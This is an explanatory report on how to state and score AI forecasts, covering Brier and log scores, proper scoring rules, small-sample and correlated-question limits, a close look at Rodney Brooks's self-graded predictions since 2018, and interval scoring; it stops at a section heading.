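# Calibration of individual AI forecasts: stating predictions, scoring them, and allowing for what no model foresees

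## What calibration means and how a forecast is scored

Researchers, company leaders, investors and officials publish many predictions about AI, such as when a system will pass a certain test, how much of the world's software AI will write, or in which year a laboratory will reach its goal. Calibration is one measure of how much trust such predictions deserve. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Much of the method for checking this comes from meteorology. A weather office states a chance of rain every day, learns the result by evening, and after a few years has thousands of forecasts of the same kind of event. A person who writes about AI may make a dozen predictions a year, all on different matters, some of which nobody can settle for a decade. Calibration is calculated the same way for both, but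 the result is much weaker evidence about the person than about the weather office.

### Turning a claim into a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is to happen by a given date. For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2028, at least half of the year's papers in one named mathematics journal will credit an AI system with the main proof. The sentence "AI will soon transform mathematics" has no date and does not define the event. Two readers could look at the same year of published proofs and disagree about whether the transformation had come, and the author could side with either of them.

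Such a forecast also needs resolution criteria, meaning a written rule, a source and a date by which somebody decides the question. Resolution is the act of deciding it. (Statisticians often use "resolution" for something else, the property that goes by the name of discrimination below.)

Even a forecast in this form can't be judged well from one outcome. If the journal passes the halfway mark in 2028, that won't prove the forecaster who said 30% wrong, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testing any other forecast requires a collection of forecasts and a way of adding them up.

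### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Imagine two forecasters, Ruth and Tomas, who answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions. Ten of the 20 events happen.

Ruth forecasts a 50% chance for every event, and half of the events happen. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others. She lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

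Tomas calls ten of the events 95% likely and the other ten 5% likely. Seven of the first ten happen, and three of the second ten. He clearly knows something, since the events he favours happen more than twice as often as the ones he dismisses. But his calibration is bad, because events he calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time.

One of the two faults is easier to repair than the other. A reader who knows Tomas's habits can translate his forecasts, reading 70% wherever he says 95% and 30% wherever he says 5%, but no translation will extract information from Ruth's answers. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, make the general point that a statistical correction can always enforce calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. For an individual forecaster, though, the reader needs a long record to learn the translation from.

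### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The best-known one comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to stop a practice that he called hedging or playing the system, in which a forecaster works out which forecast will please the verification scheme instead of which weather is coming. For yes-or-no questions his score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

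Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Picking probabilities at random is worse than always saying 50%, since it scores about 0.33 on average.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

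log score = average of ln(p) for events that happened and ln(1 − p) for events that did not

The best possible log score is 0, and every other value is negative. A forecaster who always says 50% scores −0.69. Some authors reverse the sign and call the result "log loss", so lower is better.

The table below shows five invented forecasts, scored by hand under both rules. One of them concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems.

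| Question | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory releases its next model by June | 90% | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| The record on a benchmark passes 80% by September | 80% | yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| A parliament passes a named AI bill by December | 70% | no | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| A chip maker doubles its sales within the year | 30% | no | 0.09 | −0.36 |
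| Two named companies merge by December | 10% | no | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.128 | −0.40 |

Both averages are well above the standard set by someone who says 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the bill that failed to pass. If the forecaster had given that bill a 99% chance instead of 70%, its squared gap would have risen to 0.98 and the Brier score to 0.226, still slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The bill's logarithm would have fallen to −4.61 and the log score to −1.08, far worse than the −0.69 earned by always saying 50%. At 100%, the log score would have been minus infinity, and it would have stayed there however accurate later forecasts were.

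When Metaculus, a platform on which thousands of people post probabilities, reviewed its AI questions in 2023, it found that the choice of score affected how its two methods of combining users' forecasts compared. One of the methods pushes the combined forecast towards the extremes. On questions with a numerical answer, the two methods scored about the same under a bounded relative of the Brier score. Under the log score, the method that pushes towards the extremes did worse, because the crowd had been overconfident on some questions and the method increased that overconfidence.

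The log score's severity is a problem when judges make mistakes. If a judge misreads one outcome in fifty, a forecaster who is certain of an event should expect the best score from saying 98%, while saying 100% risks an infinite penalty for the judge's error. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that such errors are common enough to matter, since automated checking in an earlier data set had an error rate of 1% to 5%.

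The Brier score also combines calibration and discrimination in a single figure, and one can take it apart again. Murphy published the usual method in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by stated probability, and the average splits into three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency within its group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency within each group and the overall share b. For Ruth the sum is 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. For Tomas it is 0.25 + 0.0625 − 0.04 = 0.2725. Tomas knows more than Ruth but scores worse, because his overconfidence adds 0.0625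 to his score and his knowledge subtracts only 0.04. If he had said 70% and 30%, his miscalibration would have been zero and his score 0.21.

The split works less well on mixed questions than on rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, studied a four-year tournament whose questions ranged from elections to disease counts. Over a thousand days of rain forecasts, the share of "yes" outcomes is how often it rained, but over such a mixture it depends on how each question was worded. Rewording "will the bill pass" as "will the bill fail" changes the miscalibration and discrimination terms but not the total score. Merkle and Hartman average over the possible wordings to avoid this problem. A list of AI predictions is a similar mixture, so the total score is safer to rely on than its parts.

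Calibration alone is not safe to rely on, as an example in Paleka and colleagues' paper shows. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one of them becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but anyone would prefer her list. It also scores better under both scoring rules, though by different margins. Her Brier score is 0.0085 against 0.0099, an improvement of about a seventh. Her log score is −0.032 against −0.056, a penalty more than two fifths smaller.

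The Brier margin is small because rare events generally carry little weight in that score. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 questions with a 5% chance. The first foresees every rare event but has no skill on the even questions, and scores about 0.125. The second has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the score on the even questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and so looks better overall, with a score of about 0.10. Paleka and colleagues recommend computing the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. Their advice is sound for predictions of things that seemed improbable at the time, which include many of the AI predictions readers care about most.

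Brier scores are reported on two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so a rain forecast is penalised once under "rain" and again under "no rain". Scores run from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% earns 0.5. Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on this scale, while always forecasting 30%, the actual frequency of rain, would have scored 0.42. For yes-or-no questions, dividing by two converts a score to the 0 to 1 scale, which makes those figures 0.095 and 0.21. Merkle and Hartman also use the 0 to 2 scale, while Metaculus uses the 0 to 1 scale. A reader who forgets to convert can mistake a good forecaster for a poor one. From here on, this report uses the 0 to 1 scale.

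### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Brier wanted a score that nobody could play. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q and considers stating some other figure, p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

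Nothing that the forecaster says can change the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best policy is to state one's true belief. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy, and both the Brier score and the log score qualify. (The report became a 2007 journal article, to which the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) attributes the complete characterisation of such rules.)

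A scoring rule can reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the absolute gap between probability and outcome, rather than the squared gap used in the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but saying 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises it from 0.21 to 0.30. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is also a poor guide, since it rewards 51% and 99% alike.

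A small change to a score can make it improper. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, shown as a percentage. On ForecastBench, a running test of human and machine forecasters, superforecasters (people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 at the time, which becomes 70.6%. The best language models had 0.103, or 67.9%. Kučinskas and colleagues say the index remains strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader correctly objected in the comments that, for a single question, the index depends only on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. That incentive fades over a long list of unrelated questions, so the index does little harm on a large leaderboard, but it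 would be a bad way to reward one person for one prediction.

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and choosing one means choosing which mistakes matter. Gneiting and Raftery describe one way to see this, in which many readers each act if the probability of an event exceeds their own threshold. A proper score adds up the losses these readers suffer when the forecast misleads them. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as great at 1% as at 50%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a 1% catastrophe therefore has reason to prefer the log score, while the Brier score is good enough for someone choosing between two roughly even options.

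### How much one person's record can prove

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 80% on each of 20 independent questions. The expected number of hits is 16, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is the square root of 20 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 1.8. In about one case in five, this forecaster will get 14 hits or fewer and appear overconfident, as if events given 80% happened only 70% of the time. A forecaster who really is that overconfident will get 16 hits or more in nearly one case in four, and so appear well calibrated.

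How many questions would settle it? Statisticians usually fix two error rates in advance. A 5% two-sided test wrongly convicts a calibrated forecaster, of overconfidence or underconfidence, one time in 20. A power of 80% means that the test catches the person whose true rate is 70% four times in five. The corresponding points on the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and the required number is approximately

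n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

It takes roughly 140 independent predictions, all made at 80%, to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. A forecaster whose predictions range from 5% to 95% needs several times as many to test each level. Very few people have published that many dated, checkable predictions about AI.

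Large errors take fewer questions to detect. By the same formula, about 16 questions are enough to identify someone who says 80% about things that happen half the time. A short record can therefore show that a forecaster is bad, but it provides little evidence that a forecaster is good.

The scores are just as noisy. Metaculus's 2023 review covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. Critics had called this close to chance. Metaculus replied with a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right and drew the 64 outcomes repeatedly. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The reply is fair, but it also means that 64 questions, even with about two thousand forecasters, were too few to distinguish a perfectly calibrated crowd from one with moderate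 faults. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which looked for a tendency to expect progress too soon and found only weak and inconclusive evidence.

Comparing two good forecasters is harder still, even when both answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different questions are not directly comparable. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another. The design could reliably detect an average change in log score only if it was at least 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the set-up. The observed changes were between 0.008 and 0.022, and in three of the four set-ups chance could easily have produced them.

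*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, reports a similar calculation for agents that are slightly better or worse than the consensus of a prediction market. For simulated differences of 0.003 to 0.008 on the benchmark's own measure, a reliable comparison takes 2,200 to 15,500 predictions. That many predictions is feasible for a computer program but not for someone who writes about AI in their spare time, so small differences between human forecasters near the top of a ranking will mostly be impossible to measure reliably.

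### Questions with a shared cause

All of these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent, meaning that knowing the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. Questions about AI usually aren't independent. Suppose progress in some year is faster than almost everyone expected. Benchmark records fall early, companies release models ahead of schedule, revenue and demand for chips exceed plans, and legislators who had meant to wait begin drafting bills. If someone made 20 predictions about that year, their results would depend largely on how well they predicted the speed of progress.

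Medical researchers know the problem from trials that recruit many patients at few clinics. Patients of the same clinic resemble one another, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred strangers. The standard correction, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains, multiplies the sampling variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of patients per clinic and r is the correlation between any two of them. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

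effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The result falls from n when r is 0 to a single observation when r is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* illustrates the latter case with a practice whose patients are all identical, so there is no advantage in measuring more than one.

For the forecaster with 20 predictions at 80%, if the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.3, the effective number of predictions is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20/6.7, or about 3. The standard deviation of the number of hits rises from 1.8 to 4.6. Adding more predictions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. The 140 questions in the earlier calculation would also have an effective number of about 3. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the effective number cannot exceed 20.

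Suppose three years in four are fast, and 93% of the predicted events happen in a fast year but only 42% in a slow one. Over many years, each event has about an 80% chance of happening, and the correlation between any two is about 0.3. A forecaster who says 80% for every event has given each one the correct probability. But in a fast year about 19 of the 20 events happen and the forecaster seems underconfident, while in a slow year about 8 happen and the forecaster seems very overconfident. The count will rarely be near the 16 that an 80% forecast implies. One year's results therefore depend mostly on whether the year was fast or slow, and are very weak evidence of how good the forecaster is.

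The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula simplifies by treating every pair of questions alike. Two benchmark records will move together more closely than a benchmark record and an act of parliament. If half of a person's 80% forecasts say that something will happen and the other half say that something will not, a year of fast progress produces extra hits among the former and extra misses among the latter, so the errors partly cancel. They don't cancel this way if faster progress makes every item on the list more likely to come true. Enthusiasts and sceptics both tend to write one-sided lists.

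The sources on forecasting directly support the general worry, though not any particular value of r. Metaculus concedes that a mistake about a basic driver of AI progress, such as access to hardware, can spoil forecasts on other questions. Its simulation nevertheless drew the 64 outcomes independently, so the true spread of possible scores was probably wider than it reported. Paleka and colleagues describe the same dependence among political questions, many of which in 2025 depended on who had won the 2024 American presidential election. They also note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about the real world.

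They also point out that honest forecasts get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but are not necessarily the best way to come first. Among many contestants, the winner is likely to be someone who guessed correctly about the cause the questions share, treated that guess as certain and answered every question accordingly. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning. In AI, the natural bet of this kind is on the speed of progress. After a fast year, the top forecaster will often be someone who was sure it would be fast, and the ranking doesn't show whether that person had good reasons or would have been just as sure before a slow year.

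## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions, 2018 to 2026

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, a maker of cleaning robots. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review it every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He complained that pundits make wild predictions about AI and take no responsibility for them, and he wanted people to be able to hold him to his own. He has kept the promise so far, so outsiders can examine eight years of his verdicts.

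### Three kinds of date

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, used three kinds of date. "No earlier than 2028" means the event will not happen before 2028, "by 2027" means it will happen by the end of 2027, and "not in my lifetime" means it will not happen before 2050. Some entries combine the first two to give a window. No entry has a probability. By a hand count, the three tables contain 43 entries and 53 dates, of which 36 are "no earlier than", six are "not in my lifetime", ten are "by" and one is a bare year. Brooks will therefore be right on 42 of the 53 dates if none of the events happens.

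Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. Electric cars could use the same brakes and tyres as petrol cars, and draw on a century of experience in manufacturing them. Nobody had demonstrated anything close to a hyperloop, a system for moving passengers through long sealed tubes, so he put regular service beyond 2050. He also allowed for slow adoption, and tested his reasoning on IPv6, an internet addressing scheme that engineers had defined by 1996. He would have expected it to be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 its share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the category. His method was far too optimistic in that case, although many readers thought his list was pessimistic.

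The table shows five entries, with the outcomes and verdicts that Brooks (2026) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, updated to July 2026. Waymo is a driverless-taxi company owned by Google.

| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Outcome so far | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 | right, decided early |
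| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human helpers | "hemming and hawing" |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment no earlier than 2028 | no plausible demonstration | right, the second date decided early |
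| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, deployment 2025 | fluent chatbots without, in his view, a lasting memory | too optimistic |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | no earlier than 2023, by 2027 | large language models | right |

A prediction can be marked right whether the outcome was close to its threshold or far from it. Brooks also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers were offended by his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Brooks marks the prediction as right but calls it wildly optimistic, and it would have earned the same mark if the share had reached 29%.

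### How the grading changed

*Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), his first review, marked accurate predictions in green, those that had been too pessimistic in red, and those that had been too optimistic in blue. Brooks also considered a lighter blue for "no earlier than" dates that had turned green although the event still hadn't happened years later, which would have helped with cases like the electric cars. By the start of 2023 the list had 14 green entries (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*).

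Waymo's service in San Francisco was the first serious candidate for red. Brooks (2025) admitted that it looked and felt like what he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. In the same review he added the verdict "hemming and hawing" for cases where something he had expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but isn't what everyone had been promised. He doesn't consider Waymo's cars driverless, because they call on people in a control centre when they get stuck.

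There is a fair case for this. Brooks had already written in January 2019 that "driverless" excluded a human operating the car remotely, so he didn't invent the condition after Waymo succeeded. The helpers also matter to the business and to reliability. A main reason for building driverless taxis was to save the cost of a driver. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

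However, Brooks himself explains that the helpers don't steer or brake. They give advice, such as telling a car to go round a truck that is not going to move, and it is debatable whether that counts as operating the car. In the 2018 entry he didn't mention remote staff. He commented only that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already provide such a service. An outside judge with only that text would probably have marked the prediction too pessimistic by about eight years. The new verdict also softens mistakes of pessimism, and Brooks has no equivalent for mistakes of optimism. He is open about the motive in a later post, where he writes, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions."

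In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in late July 2026, Brooks (2026) scored seven predictions before their dates arrived, some about six months early and others about 18. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he marked them all right. The seventh was a "by" date, for sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026. He marked it too optimistic after one of the two companies in the business paused its flights for two years. Each early score is a forecast, though a fairly safe one. For example, Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to make his score on the taxi prediction wrong.

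For that entry, Brooks relaxed the definition to count taxis with remote helpers. The change was not self-serving, because it made his prediction harder to satisfy, and the prediction still held. But he did not apply the same definition to the San Francisco entry, where it would have turned "hemming and hawing" into a clear miss.

Nineteen dates remain open, five of them "not in my lifetime". Seventeen of the 19 will come out right if nothing happens.

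The 2018 post dates the first, restricted driverless taxi service to no earlier than 2022, but the 2025 and 2026 scorecards give the date as 2021, although Brooks says he has never altered the original text. This looks like a copying error and does not affect his verdict, but it makes the prediction slightly easier to satisfy. The discrepancy is a good reason for someone other than the forecaster to keep a copy.

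### Putting probabilities on the list

A Brier score needs a probability for each event, and the list has none. A scorer could read "it will not happen before 2032" literally, as a forecast of 0%, though few people who use such phrases mean that. Otherwise the scorer has to guess how confident Brooks was.

Four of the six Brooks claims scored below set a "no earlier than" date: electric cars will not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, driverless taxis will not serve 50 big cities before 2028, no laboratory will demonstrate the parcel robot before 2025, and no city will have a taxi service like Waymo's before 2032. The other two set a "by" date: the next big thing will emerge by 2027, and companies will deploy the conversational agent by 2025. He grades five as right and the conversational agent claim as wrong. If the San Francisco taxis count as driverless, four are right. The scores assume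 that the early verdicts hold.

| Assumed confidence | Brier score on his grading | Brier score if the San Francisco taxis count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in every claim | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 90% in every claim | 0.143 | 0.277 |
| 70% in every claim | 0.157 | 0.223 |
| 95% in the four "no earlier than" claims, 60% in the two "by" claims | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| 70% in the four "no earlier than" claims, 95% in the two "by" claims | 0.211 | 0.278 |

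The best of these figures, 0.088, is close to the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, though the questions were quite different. The worst are worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Nothing Brooks wrote in 2018 shows which row is correct. The verdict on one taxi service affects the score at least as much as the guess about his confidence does. At an assumed confidence of 90%, it changes the score by 0.13.

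The score also depends on which entries are chosen. Adding ten more correct "no earlier than" claims at 90% would cut the second row's score from 0.143 to 0.06, and the list has plenty of them. Many of these claims are right for the same reason, that new machines generally reach the market late, so a long run of correct ones is weaker evidence than it seems.

A prediction that nothing will happen is still informative when prominent people are predicting the opposite, as they were in 2017. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around that time. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Suppose an executive gave an 80% chance of driverless cars by 2021 and Brooks gave 10%. The executive's squared gap would be 0.64 and Brooks's would be 0.01. The record is good evidence that Brooks judged the speed of deployment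 better than the car industry's spokesmen did, but it can't show whether he judged it better than a moderate sceptic who would have put most of the same events a few years earlier or later.

### The "next big thing"

Brooks also tried to forecast a breakthrough without naming it. In 2018 the leading technique in AI was deep learning, which trains networks made of many layers of simple artificial neurons. Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it, and that earlier claimants to the title would come to nothing.

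A year later a reader asked which papers he meant. Brooks found the question funny. He replied that researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year and nobody could know which line of work would succeed. He claimed to predict only the trend, much as one can predict from evolutionary theory that creatures will adapt to their surroundings but not what they will look like.

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT came to public attention in December 2022. In his review a month later, Brooks still suggested that the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Brooks did not call "ChatGPT and friends" the "indisputable next big thing" until January 2024. He now counts large language models as the fulfilment of his prediction and points to *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind them, as the work already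 in print. In 2026 he answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen them coming. He wrote that he had been right that something would arrive and lucky with the date, but had "no idea it would be LLMs".

One can dispute the success on two grounds. First, large language models are deep-learning networks, as Brooks's own 2026 account of them makes clear, so they are hardly "beyond deep learning" in a technical sense. Brooks gave a good reply to this within days or weeks of the original post, when a commenter objected that deep learning would not go away. He said he meant a change of "poster child", with a new bubble of hype around it. As a test, he suggested that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than deep learning. That could have served as a resolution criterion, but in his 2024 verdict he appealed to general public attention and cited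 no count of applications. Second, a judge who dated the emergence of ChatGPT to December 2022 would say that it came a month too early for the window.

The detail about existing papers adds little. If neuro-symbolic AI had succeeded instead, Brooks could have found a precursor in the 2017 literature just as easily. Inventions are hard to predict in detail for general reasons, but here the crucial paper had already been public for six months, and Brooks still had no reason to single it out.

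Brooks's five-year window proved correct, and New Savanna (2024), a blog that reprinted part of his 2024 review, gives his explanation that he had found the common thread in AI's past "next big things" and how long they take. A guesser could also have been right. If such things arrive at random, with the same chance every year and about once a decade on average, the chance that the first one after January 2018 falls in 2023 to 2027 is about 24%, and no other average rate raises it above 25%. If someone who truly understood how often they arrive would have given the window an 80% chance, a correct window is more than three times as likely from that person as from a guesser. On that assumption, Brooks's success is useful evidence that he had this understanding, though far from proof.

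That calculation assumes that everyone can recognise a next big thing. AI has rarely gone five years without some technique attracting excitement and money. If an author grading his own prediction would find an acceptable candidate by luck alone in six out of ten five-year periods, the ratio falls from over three to about 1.3, and the hit provides almost no evidence.

Brooks's 2018 forecast that a big thing was due by 2027 was also of little use for predicting anything else, even to Brooks. His entry on conversational agents assumed a quick path from laboratory demonstrations to home speakers such as Amazon Echo. Language models then changed what a conversational agent was, and in 2026 he wondered whether the original goal might have been met if they had never arrived. Someone who believed the forecast in 2018 would have had reason to doubt that deep learning would stay in fashion, but would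 not have known to prepare for machines that write essays and computer programs.

### Grading one's own predictions

Brooks wrote the predictions and is their only official judge, which has advantages. He knows what he meant, he has worked in the field for 50 years, and he does tedious work that few outsiders would do for free. He also publishes his reasons with his verdicts, so readers can disagree with them. He admits mistakes, such as being too optimistic about the conversational agent and forgetting in 2025 to grade the demonstration of the parcel robot.

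Brooks may favour himself when he scores his own predictions, and his treatment of Waymo suggests that he sometimes does. But he refused to count ChatGPT as the conversational agent described in his predictions, even though accepting it would have improved his score. ChatGPT met half of the description, and a lenient judge might have accepted it. In both cases he took the stricter view of what counts as the promised technology. His verdicts seem to follow his scepticism about AI at least as closely as his interest in being right, and the two usually lead to the same verdict because most of his dates predict delay.

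Another weakness, harder to see, is what the tables leave out. Just below the AI table in 2018, Brooks wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". By 2025 he was describing language models that translate between languages and answer questions on almost any topic. It is arguable whether these models refute his prediction, but he has never had to grade it because it has no date and no row in the table. He does volunteer one large surprise, the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket from 46 launches in its first eight years to 582 in total by the end of 2025. That doesn't count against him either, because no entry covered it.

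Like Brooks, the *State of AI Report*, an investor's yearly review of the field, grades its own predictions. But it mostly predicts that particular events will happen within a year, so it is usually wrong when nothing happens. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The ten predictions from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

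By one reading of the list, only five of the 69 predict that something will stay the same or not happen, for example that Nvidia's rivals will make no dent in its market position. Four of those five were hits and one was a partial hit. The hit rate for the other 64 is 45%. Five is a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if predicting no change is easier, and it makes comparing the report's hit rate with Brooks's many green entries almost meaningless.

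The report's verdicts can also be generous. One prediction said an image-recognition model would match a record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model cited as proof reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the report counted the prediction as a hit. Another prediction said authorities would investigate a generative-AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election. The report graded it a partial hit and explained, "Not yet, but there's still time." To its credit, the report publishes the wording, grade and reasoning for every prediction in a file that anyone can download to grade the predictions again.

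Brooks's newer predictions will be harder to regrade. In January 2025 he promised a new set for the following decade, with "real meat" for judging accuracy. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, the set he published that spring, has a single horizon of 2036, no dates for particular events and no probabilities. One of the five is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and Brooks will judge each January whether that still holds.

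## Ninety per cent intervals in the Carlini survey and the Steinhardt contest

A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the answer nine times in ten. By convention, the forecaster leaves a 5% chance that the answer lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. In 2018, for example, a forecaster might have given a 90% interval of 5% to 20% for electric cars' share of US sales in 2026. Unlike someone setting a one-sided limit, such as Brooks's 30%, that forecaster would have had to judge how slow the growth could be as well as how fast.

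A range also avoids badly placed thresholds. If everyone expects an AI system to score between 40% and 70% on some test, asking whether it will pass 95% produces tiny probabilities that hardly distinguish one forecaster from another. Ranges don't suit events that either happen or don't, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, or divided beliefs, such as that a score will either stay where it is, because nobody works on the problem, or jump by 30 points. Expressing a divided belief takes a full probability distribution, which gives a probability to every possible result.

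### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that turn out to contain the answer. For 90% intervals it should be close to 90%, but a forecaster can reach that figure without knowing anything, by giving nine ranges so wide that they can't fail and one so narrow that it can't succeed. Gneiting and Raftery describe a score that prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% interval it is

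interval score = width + 20 × (distance from the range to the answer, if the answer falls outside)

A lower score means a better forecast. Suppose Ingrid and Paul both forecast next year's best result on a benchmark. Ingrid's interval is 60% to 70%, and Paul's is 40% to 90%.

| Actual result | Ingrid's interval score | Paul's interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 10 | 50 |
| 72% | 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 | 50 |
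| 75% | 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 | 50 |
| 95% | 10 + 20 × 25 = 510 | 50 + 20 × 5 = 150 |

Now suppose they both forecast many benchmarks. If Ingrid's ranges contain the answer seven times in ten and otherwise miss by five points on average, her average score is 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40, which beats Paul's even if he never misses. Her 70% coverage shows that she is overconfident, but her forecasts are still more useful than his. If her misses average ten points, her average score is 70 and Paul wins.

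Because of the factor of 20, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the range they actually believe. Raising the top of a range by one point always adds one point for width, and it removes 20 points of penalty whenever the answer lies well above the range. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an answer above the range is more than one in 20. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves out exactly 5% of the probability at each end.

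The score is in the units of the question, so it is hard to average across questions with different units. A miss of $50 billion on a company's value would outweigh every miss on a percentage unless the scorer first put the questions on a common scale.

Coverage is easier to compare, and a short record can also reveal serious overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster who gives 15 independent 90% ranges will miss four or more only about one time in 18. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer half the time will get 12 or more of the 15 right less than one time in 50.

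### Overconfidence before any answer is known

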